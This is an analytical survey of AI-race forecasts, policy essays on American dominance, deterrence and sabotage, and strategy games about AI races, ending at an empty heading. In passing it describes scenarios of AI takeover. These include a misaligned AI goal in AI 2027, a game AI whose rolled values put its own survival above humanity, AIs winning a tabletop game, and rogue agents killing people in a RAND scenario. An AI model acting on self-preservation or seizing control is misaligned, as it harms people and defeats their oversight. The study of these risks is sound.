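The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. Before publication, Lifland described it as partly a recommendation, in which the American government acts as the authors hope it will. The probability of the scenario's ending would therefore depend heavily on whether governments take the advice.

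### Comparing the leads with real ones

*AI 2027* put China about six months behind in mid-2026, which has held up fairly well. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the real gap was about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. The update's authors suspect the index understates the gap, because with a four-month lag a Chinese company should already have had a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and they thought none did.

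Small errors in the index make a large difference to the estimate. The best models gain about 15 points a year, so a four-month gap is only 5 points. If the index overrated Chinese models by 2.5 points, the true gap would be six months.

Chatbot votes on Arena suggest a longer lag, but they are an unreliable measure of it. In November 2026, the best Chinese model scored below the nine-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, but so did Anthropic's own newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

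Release dates can also give the wrong size for a lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, which was about as good. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was longer, because OpenAI probably had a model of similar ability some months before it released o1. If OpenAI had held such a model back for four months and DeepSeek had held R1 back for one, the true gap would have been four months (1 + 4 − 1).

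For American companies, the evidence fits Veld's one-month gaps better than a steady lead of three to nine months. First place on Arena passed from Google to Anthropic and back to Google between August 2025 and October 2026. A company that was always at least three months ahead and released its models promptly would probably have stayed in first place. A company could still have had a long lead with an unreleased model, but Lifland expects companies in a close race to hold their models back for less time, which would make such a lead less likely.

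The real multiplier is also still small. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI roughly doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. Research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments take time and computing power. With a multiplier below 2, China's four months amounted to less than eight months of unaided research, compared with 35 months in the story's August 2027.

### Later dates and slower takeoffs

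Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the authors began writing *AI 2027*, but it had moved later by the time the scenario came out. The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. By the time of the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, though he still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland's median was about 2035.

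In mid-2026 the forecasts became slightly earlier again. The authors estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the story. All of these forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically possible, so they would be too early if a government slowed it down.

A later date doesn't by itself change who wins. Veld thinks a scenario like his could unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of the takeoff matters more. The authors have become somewhat more cautious about takeoff speed. Their model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI after a discovery, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

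A slower takeoff makes the same lead much less valuable. In *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence, so a two-month lead covers 22% of the takeoff. Lifland's median for a similar period, starting from a slightly weaker milestone, is two years, so the same lead covers 8%. He gives about a one-in-five chance that the period will last ten years or more, in which case two months cover less than 2%.

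### Why a detailed story is not a probability

Each added detail makes a story less likely to happen exactly as written. Lifland says the authors tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, he recalled putting the chance of the particular kind of goal they gave Agent-4 at perhaps 10% or 20%.

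Combining this with Kokotajlo's 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 gives a 2% to 4% chance of both, if the two are independent. Lifland also thinks a misaligned AI would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, which would bring the chance of the "race" ending below 1% to 2%. That range doesn't yet account for the theft of Agent-2, the committee's vote or the treaty with China. These numbers come from two people, and the events may not be independent, but the chance of the exact story is clearly tiny.

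The chance that an AI takes over in *some* way can still be high, because it includes every other date, goal and sequence of events that leads to a takeover. Kokotajlo can therefore expect *AI 2027* to be wrong in most of its details and still hold the 70% probability of disaster that people often quote from him.

Choosing the most likely event at every step can also give a misleading picture. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picked the more likely option would never include one, yet the chance of at least one over three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). For this reason, the authors tried not to make their story too calm, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

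Lifland says the authors wrote a scenario partly because it feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. A scenario may also lead readers to overestimate how likely the ending they have just read is. The authors wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. They added the other partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

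## Odds of American dominance implied by national-project and deterrence essays

The best-known essays on how the United States should handle advanced AI don't estimate how likely the country is to dominate the world. They recommend policies, such as racing China to superintelligence or sabotaging anyone who tries to get there first, and each policy makes sense only at some probabilities of success. To be consistent, an author who recommends racing must usually put the probability of success above some threshold, and one who recommends against racing must put it below. These limits are loose because the threshold can be anywhere from 0% to above 90%, depending on how bad the author thinks a failed race would be.

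### When racing is worth the risk

Suppose racing brings dominance with probability *p* and fails otherwise. Let *G* be how much better dominance would be than not racing, and *C* how much worse a failed race would be than not racing. On average, racing is worthwhile if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

An author who sets *G* at 3 and *C* at 1 should recommend racing if the chance of dominance is above 25%. An author who expects a failed race to end in nuclear war might set *G* at 1 and *C* at 9, and should recommend racing only if the chance is above 90%. Both could put the chance at 50% and still give opposite advice.

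The formula gives only a bound on an author's probability estimate. If the first author recommends racing, readers can infer an estimate above 25%, but it could be 26% or 95%.

The threshold also depends on what happens if the United States stays out of the race. Say an author scores American dominance at 100, a failed race at −50 and a stable peace without a race at 0. Then *G* is 100, *C* is 50 and the threshold is 33%. If the author expects China to race anyway and scores the result of staying out at −50, *G* rises to 150 and *C* falls to zero. Racing is then worthwhile at any probability of winning above zero. An author who fears a Chinese victory enough can therefore recommend racing while thinking that the United States will probably lose.

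### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* comes close to this last case. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over Iraq in the Gulf War. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", even over a nuclear power, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves very rapidly.

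He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least ten times. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of normal progress, which just reaches his Gulf War range. A four-month lead, about the measured gap between American and Chinese models in mid-2026, equals little more than three years. For four months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run at 60 times its normal speed.

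Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for safety. He thinks developers may have to pause for six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure they can control their AI. A country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause. With only a two-month lead, it would fall four months behind a rival that kept going, so he expects it wouldn't pause.

He is confident about what a long lead would bring, but not that the United States will have one. In 2024 he expected American companies to be well ahead in algorithms, with an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he also expected China to steal those algorithms unless security improved very soon. He thought China might also build the largest clusters faster than the United States, since in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in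 total.

His advice therefore depends on how much a government project would change the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year lead brings dominance 90% of the time, and that the United States has a 10% chance of such a lead without the project and 50% with it. The project would then raise the chance of American dominance from 9% to 45%. Someone could recommend it because of that 36-point gain and still think American dominance is less likely than not.

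*IV. The Project*, the next chapter, describes the project as a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to a nationalised laboratory. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. One of Aschenbrenner's reasons for the project is that he thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government.

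Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China a deal rather than use its advantage for conquest. It would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for limits on dangerous AI. In Bostrom's terms, the United States would have a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use most of it.

### Whether racing makes China race

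In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't in anyone's interest, including the likely winner's. They start from payoffs that favour racing, then lower them, first for the added risk of catastrophe when both sides race and then for the chance that the winner gets no decisive advantage. These are the resulting payoffs for the United States:

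| | China does not race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States races | 3 | 1 |
| The United States does not race | 3 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table racing is never worse than not racing, and it is better if China races. If the United States could not affect China's choice, even a small chance that China would race would be a reason for the United States to race too.

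Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on their other claim, that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. Suppose China has a 20% chance of racing if the United States doesn't, and 80% if it does. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) and not racing 2.4 (0.8 × 3). If the chances are instead 60% and 80%, racing is still worth 1.4, but not racing is worth only 1.2 (0.4 × 3). They warn against reading much into the payoffs beyond their order, so the exact point at which racing becomes the better choice means little. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how China would respond.

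As evidence that China might hold back, they argue that there was no race to AGI in mid-2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights. They also cite research that found no sign in public statements or spending that China was racing to build AGI.

### Amodei's unipolar and bipolar worlds

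In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the world would be bipolar if China could get that many chips, and that otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such AI, making the world unipolar for a time.

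Amodei gives no probability for either world. He says it is "unclear" whether the unipolar world would last, though it might, because AI can help build better AI. The bipolar world might not last, because China, with equally good AI, could put more of its talent and money into military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage".

Amodei advises enforcing export controls on chips. Suppose these reduce China's chance of getting enough chips from 90% to 40%, and a temporary American lead becomes permanent one time in five. The chance of lasting dominance by the United States and its allies then rises from 2% (0.1 × 0.2) to 12% (0.6 × 0.2). Export controls would do far less harm than a failed race, so a much smaller gain could justify them. They could even make sense to someone who saw no chance of lasting American dominance and only wanted to prevent China's. Amodei's advice is therefore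 very weak evidence of what odds he would give.

He argued that smuggling couldn't make up the difference. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought a country could hide a purchase of that size but could hardly hide one of $10 billion. He expected the gap in computing power to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. Judging by the mid-2026 estimate of a four-month gap in model quality, the world still looked closer to bipolar than unipolar. However, American companies could have far more chips without having much better models.

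### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought on economic dominance describes a way to win without attacking anyone. Today a country that produces a quarter of world output and grows as fast as everyone else keeps its quarter. If AI and robots can do all the work, though, output can pay for more workers, who produce more output, and larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

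*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the speed. Take two isolated economies that start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller has reached 100 and the leader's share has risen from 60% to 86%. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

Trade changes the result because countries that trade grow as one bloc. A leader with 25% of world output would lose to the other 75% if they traded with each other and had the same AI, so it must first pass 50%. Davidson thinks the United States might pass that mark. Britain's weight in the world economy grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already exceed 50%.

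Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and German factories might then build the new robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country "likely could" outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He finds it most plausible that the United States and its allies would do this to authoritarian countries by extending the chip controls.

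That "likely" applies to only one step. If, for illustration, the United States has an 80% chance of leading in AI, a 50% chance of then producing more than half of world output and a 20% chance of then making the effort, and the effort works 70% of the time, the overall chance is 5.6%. A reader who expects a wide American-led bloc to hold firm could reasonably raise the 20% to 60%, which would triple the result. The dominant actor would then be an alliance rather than the United States alone.

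In an online discussion of the argument, one participant went further and suggested that if takeoff were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might let even a country as small as Israel outgrow the rest of the world, barring war or an embargo. They agreed that followers might catch up if AI progress levelled off while the industrial expansion still had many years left.

### One Western project or several

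In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the American AI companies wouldn't significantly raise the chance of the United States being first and would probably be harmful overall, though they say they are very uncertain. They argue that pooling computing power would speed up American work, but bureaucracy and weaker competition would slow it down. China might also respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan.

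Their main worry is that a small group could use a single project to seize power. That risk lowers *G*, the value of winning in the threshold formula. Suppose American dominance is worth 100 under democratic control and −100 under a dictatorship, and a failed race is worth −20. At a 10% chance of dictatorship after victory, *G* is 80 and racing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 20%. At a 40% chance of dictatorship, *G* falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 50%.

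Hadshar and Davidson also argue that the leader need not end up dominant. They propose that governments supervise the leading project closely and require it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Governments could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. They think such rules, if well implemented, could bring the risk of a decisive strategic advantage "down to very low levels". A forecaster who expects governments to adopt these rules should therefore put the probability of dominance much lower than one who doesn't.

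A later Forethought note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), considers what happens if the rules fail or nobody adopts them. If the takeoff is fast, sustained and concentrated enough, the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over by force. Other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. An international consortium would be harder to restrain, since it might control the whole supply chain.

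The note recommends that a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary agreement, and a companion piece by William MacAskill, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. The note only says which features become more desirable if a world government is a real possibility, so it does not necessarily reverse the 2024 position. Such planning is like insurance. For example, if it costs $1 and would prevent a $100 loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accidental world government is above 1%.

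### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could locate submarines, send swarms of tiny drones to disable nuclear forces and shoot down any remaining missiles. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI won't make a first strike reliable, because nobody can test one realistically and the defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks.

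A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an attacker must disable 300 warheads and has a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of disabling all 300 is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). At 99.9% per warhead, it rises to 74%. To be sure of avoiding retaliation, an attacker would therefore need extraordinary reliability on the first try and missile defences good enough to stop any warheads that survived.

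If Fearon is right, the probability of complete dominance over a nuclear power is close to zero, however large the lead. He still allows for what Hendrycks and his co-authors call subnuclear dominance, in which a state has massive economic and conventional military advantages but can't safely invade a nuclear rival.

In *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of the American missile submarines now planned would face detection methods 50 years ahead of those expected at the end of its service life. This scenario is an illustration, not a prediction. None of the senior security experts they interviewed was confident of predicting how AI would change security. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy,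 thought AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, so a country could have the best AI for years without gaining a military advantage.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to stop any country that tries to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would first spy and secretly sabotage AI training, then launch open cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres or power plants.

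They don't estimate how likely this is, but they call it the "default". They therefore reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its desert compound would be visible from space and open to attack, and burying the data centres could make construction take three to five times as long. Even without sabotage, the project might lose control of its AI, which they consider highly likely if AIs improve themselves at full speed. They fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of at least 10%. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which is more than 30,000 times lower.

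Their position needs two different probabilities. A bid for dominance must look likely enough to succeed *without* sabotage that rivals would risk a conflict to stop it, and unlikely enough to succeed *with* sabotage that nobody tries. Both fit into one calculation:

P(dominance) = P(a country tries) × P(it would succeed if left alone) × (1 − P(rivals stop it)),

where P(rivals stop it) = P(they notice in time) × P(they attack) × P(the attack works).

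Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 50% chance of trying to dominate through AI and, if it tries and is left alone, a 40% chance of succeeding. Rivals have an 80% chance of noticing the attempt, a 70% chance of attacking if they notice, and a 70% chance of stopping it if they attack. Changing one of these probabilities at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption | Chance of dominance |
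|---|---|
| Starting values | 12% |
| Attacks nearly always work (95%) | 9% |
| Attacks rarely work (20%) | 18% |
| Rivals seldom notice in time (30%) | 17% |
| Leaders believe the threat and seldom try (10%) | 2% |
| Leaders dismiss the threat and usually try (90%) | 22% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. AI might also help defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them. Missiles would then be the only reliable way to stop a project, which makes each attack much more dangerous and perhaps less likely. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so sabotage may only delay dominance, lowering the chance that it happens by 2035 more than the chance that it ever happens.

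Theft is currently easier than sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* puts the security of AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the best-equipped states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated all the leading American laboratories. A rival that can copy the leader's model has less need to attack, and the leader is less likely to get far enough ahead to dominate.

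Hendrycks and his co-authors are optimistic that countries can monitor a rival's progress. They think a single unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in iPhones would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and suggest that AI inspectors could check data centres without revealing secrets. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful, because military and civilian AI are often identical and outsiders would need intrusive access to tell them apart. Poor visibility makes a secret bid for dominance more likely to succeed. It also makes a country more likely to bomb a harmless data centre, which adds to the risk of war without making anyone dominant.

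Leaders' beliefs change the odds in the table most. Deterrence prevents attempts at dominance only if leaders already think rivals will attack in response, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that some leader won't have understood the threat. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that hidden attacks are hard to trace, so a victim may not know whom to punish. He also argues that a leader's beliefs matter even when they are wrong. If Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, but China's leaders think the United States will soon be able to carry one out, they may attack anyway.

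In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how advanced the other is, so faster and more open progress could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes developers cut corners on safety and security. A faster race would make misguided attacks rarer if Kreps is right, but would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI or have it stolen if Brundage is right.

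### The probabilities that fit each essay

The last column below uses the two sets of values from the start, in which the loss from a failed race is either a third of the gain from dominance or nine times that gain.

| Source | Position | Dominance probability that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Race, through a government project | Above 25% on the first set of values; any above zero if staying out is as bad as losing |
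| Amodei | Keep advanced chips from China | Almost any |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deter all bids for dominance | Below 90% on the second set, for a bid that rivals may sabotage |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Cooperate, and perhaps deter | Below 90% on the second set |
| Forethought, on a single project | Probably don't merge the Western projects | Any, if merging hardly changes it |
| Forethought, on growth | The leader likely could outgrow the world | Above 50%, but only given a concerted effort to block copying |
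| Forethought, on world government | Plan for the first project taking over | Above 1%, if planning costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents |
| Fearon | Nuclear deterrence survives AGI | Near zero for complete dominance over a nuclear power |

Most of these ranges overlap. A person who gave American dominance a 30% chance could agree with Aschenbrenner, Amodei or Hendrycks, depending on how much that person feared war, loss of control and a Chinese victory. Fearon's position is the hardest to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's, because the two disagree about what AI can do to a nuclear power.

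### Forecasts of a Manhattan Project, and what the government has done

Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". Metaculus forecasters broadly agree. In October 2026, their median forecast for the launch of such a project was February 2028.

A Manifold market based on his prediction, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, put the chance at 35% in January 2025, with 42 traders. That is much lower than the Metaculus median, which implies a chance of more than 50% by the end of 2028. The Manifold market is older, and its strict rules require at least 200 researchers to move to a secure location. A large programme of contracts with companies that stayed in their own offices might fit many people's idea of a Manhattan Project and still not count.

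In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The original project used 0.4% of American economic output. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner expects.

The government's main actions have been more limited. It restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race," calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. These measures hold back rivals and constrain private companies, but none creates a government project to build AGI.

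If both Metaculus medians are right, a project launched in February 2028 would have 33 months before the first AGI in November 2030. The original Manhattan Project took about 43 months from the start of the full-scale effort in December 1941 to the first test in July 1945. A new project could start with the companies' existing models and data centres if the companies agreed or the government compelled them.

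## How strategy games about AI races end

The policy essays differ on how a country would react if a rival were about to build superintelligence. Several groups have had people act this out in strategy games. In Intelligence Rising, the best-documented of these games, several teams often finish at the same time and nobody dominates. In a game run by the AI Futures Project, many sessions reportedly end with one person taking over the world. Neither group seems to have published a count of its endings, and the games' rules make different results more likely.

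### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop role-playing game about the race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge had the idea in 2017 after taking part in a three-person role-play that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

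A game usually has four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the organisers can add another company if there are enough players, and a game takes four to five hours.

Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as blockading Taiwan or opening a research centre in Africa. It also divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries each advance requires. The tree has four levels, and a team that reaches the fourth can build the most advanced AI in the game.

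Each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator, who runs the game, then works out the results of all the moves together. Teams can act in public or in secret, so a company might sign a treaty against risky research and continue the research privately. The facilitator keeps track of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and uses these and dice to decide whether a contested action succeeds.

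A team that builds the most advanced AI also has to roll for safety. The facilitator typically asks for a roll even if everyone agreed to slow down and do safety research first. If several teams have built such an AI, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. The rules therefore make a world with several advanced AIs more dangerous than a world with one, if the systems are equally safe. For example, if each system has a 70% chance of being safe, a game with three of them ends safely only 34% of the time (0.7³).

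### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the four authors helped design the game and ran all the games. Each of the three listed recurring patterns from memory and whatever notes they had, and the fourth then led a session in which they grouped the answers.

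One pattern in these games is called "Winners take all rather than winner takes all". More than one team often built the most advanced AI on the final turn, which led to a multipolar outcome. As with most other events in the games, only a rough frequency is reported.

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| More than one team builds the most advanced AI on the final turn | "Often" |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | "In quite a few games" |
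| States compete directly, often after nationalising companies | "A large minority of games" |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories | "Around a third of the most recent games" |
| A team gains a decisive cyber advantage and the game ends early | "Not frequent" |
| Somebody uses nuclear weapons | "In a few games" |
| A team that could deploy the most advanced AI delays because of safety concerns | Never |

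In the early cyber endings, which are the clearest cases of dominance, one side becomes so much better at hacking that it gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone has built the most advanced AI. More often, though, cyber power helps a team catch up. Late in the game, one alliance surprisingly often leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI research. The first alliance can then steal the second's research, sometimes on the last turn.

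In a typical attack by a runner-up, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to building the most advanced AI and launch a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal the technology. The facilitators think runners-up feel justified in attacking because they see a rival's AI as a threat to their country's existence. After running these games, the facilitators came to think that when only one AI system will be dominant, governments need an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democracies and non-democracies. But only a few games had an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and at least one team usually broke it.

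Two teams that tie can be from the same country. American companies usually sided with the American government, and China and its company acted almost as one team. If Alphabet and Microsoft both finished on the last turn and supported the American government, two teams would have the most advanced AI but only one country would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many ties were between companies from the same country.

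Players often objected that one company couldn't become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators think the players may have been right about how markets work, or may have found such an extreme outcome hard to imagine. They mention the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent. Either way, the objection probably affects the results, since a company is less likely to take over the world in a game if the people playing it don't think it can.

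### Why these rules produce ties

The two-year turns make ties much more likely. If two teams reach the fourth level in the same turn, the facilitator treats them as tied, even if one would have been months ahead in reality.

Suppose a rival is *L* months behind the leader, and the leader is equally likely to finish at any point in a 24-month turn. If *L* is at most 24, the chance that both finish in the same turn is

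P(tie) = 1 − *L*/24.

A four-month lead, roughly the gap between American and Chinese models in mid-2026, would end in a tie 83% of the time, and a one-year lead would end in one half the time. These figures are rough because teams in the game don't advance month by month, but they suggest that the game can hardly represent the short leads that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo think could be decisive.

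Breakthroughs can also spread between teams. In one of the facilitators' examples, several companies build the most advanced AI after a breakthrough becomes public. Another team may have published it, or the facilitator may have introduced it as an independent discovery. In the second case, the facilitator has helped the trailing teams catch up.

Other findings also follow partly from the rules. The facilitators report that nationalising a company is easier in China than in the United States, but they require extra checks when the American team tries it, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. They also designed the game so that companies would outpace governments that didn't act early, and then observed that companies usually did.

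The choice of teams matters too. Alphabet and Microsoft often represented the American industry, Microsoft mainly because of its investment in OpenAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that smaller start-ups were building the best products by 2024. By 2025, according to Axios, players could represent OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which one American company starts in the lead. An early version began in April 2027, when the company had just built a superhuman coder. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that begins in January 2028. By then, the company's AI codes as well as its best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. One player estimated that the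 game starts about nine months before superintelligence.

The players represent the American government, China, the company's leaders and safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. A turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator plays "Reality", meaning the rest of the world, and rolls dice when an action's result is uncertain.

Chance also determines the AIs' values. Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in a game with about a dozen people, rolled dice for its values at the start. The resulting AI would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. Adler pointed out that a human player can't plan as well as a superintelligence could, so the game may understate the AI's abilities. Another player thought the AIs in the game might be more persuasive than real ones, which would make it too easy for them to win.

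That player took part in two games with opposite results and described them online. The first resembled the project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The American leaders were more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected real ones to be. They organised an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second game, "Optimal China", China's leaders were the competent and worried ones, and they considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved as they expected real governments and companies to behave, and the AIs won easily.

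The player attributed this to the United States having much more bargaining power. Suppose American leaders think that continuing to race gives their country a 60% chance of controlling the future and China a 10% chance, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover. A deal that avoids the takeover could leave both countries better off. But if American leaders see no risk of a takeover and think they have a 95% chance of winning, they'll want at least 95% of the future in any deal, and China has almost nothing to offer them. The late start made things harder for China. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal earlier.

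At the start of "Optimal China", one company's AIs made up about 20% of the world's AI population, and at one point they made up slightly more than half. OpenBrain's share of computing power grows from 20% to 50% in one ending of *AI 2027*, so the game and the scenario seem to share assumptions. A reader of the player's account objected that there should be thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because copies of the same model can have different instructions. Someone familiar with the game replied that it did include many small groups, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people.

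Having half of the AI population doesn't necessarily mean dominating everyone else. For part of the game, the company's best model wasn't available to the public, and during that time the AI was far ahead of the rest. It is unclear from the account whether one AI or several held power at the end. It is also unclear from "the humans won" whether the pause left the United States dominant.

Each result comes from a single game, and the two games had different instructions. They suggest that a pause is more likely to succeed if the United States leads it, but they provide little evidence of how likely either outcome is. After one win in one game, the usual 95% interval for the chance of winning runs from about 3% to 100%.

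The closest thing to a count is the description of a podcast interview, *#39 - Daniel Kokotajlo*, which bills the interview as explaining why so many of these games "end with one person taking over the world" but gives no number. If the description is right, the outcomes differ sharply from those of Intelligence Rising, but the rules could explain much of the difference. The AI Futures exercise starts with one company ahead, and its short turns can preserve a two-month lead.

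### RAND's exercises for advisers

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises don't have a winner. In the published versions, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. They discuss a crisis and advise the president on how to respond. No one plays a rival country or company, and RAND writes both turns of the story in advance, so the participants' advice can't change who gets ahead.

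Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the scenario "Two Moonshots". In the first turn, participants learn that China is planning a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Because the script includes this claim, a tally of who claimed AGI first would give the United States six wins out of six.

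The participants' advice is more informative. Those who worried more about China than about AI itself wanted to slow China down or speed up American development, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. But their advice is only limited evidence of who would dominate, since the president might ignore it and China would respond.

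RAND ran the scenario "Robot Insurgency" four times. It begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Before they knew this, participants said an attack by China would be an act of war, but an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. Notetakers recorded the questions participants were trying to answer and the capabilities and plans they wished the government had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) uses these notes to suggest what the government should prepare.

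RAND doesn't publish odds for the same reason. Girven, writing for the RAND centre that runs the exercises, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By late 2025 the centre had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. More sessions can reveal more gaps in the government's plans, but they can't produce a probability of dominance while the events are scripted.

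Even a count of how often participants recommended a tougher policy would depend on who took part. In one run of "Robot Insurgency", all 11 participants were current or former officials. In another, 11 of the 12 were analysts, most of them junior.

### Games played by language models

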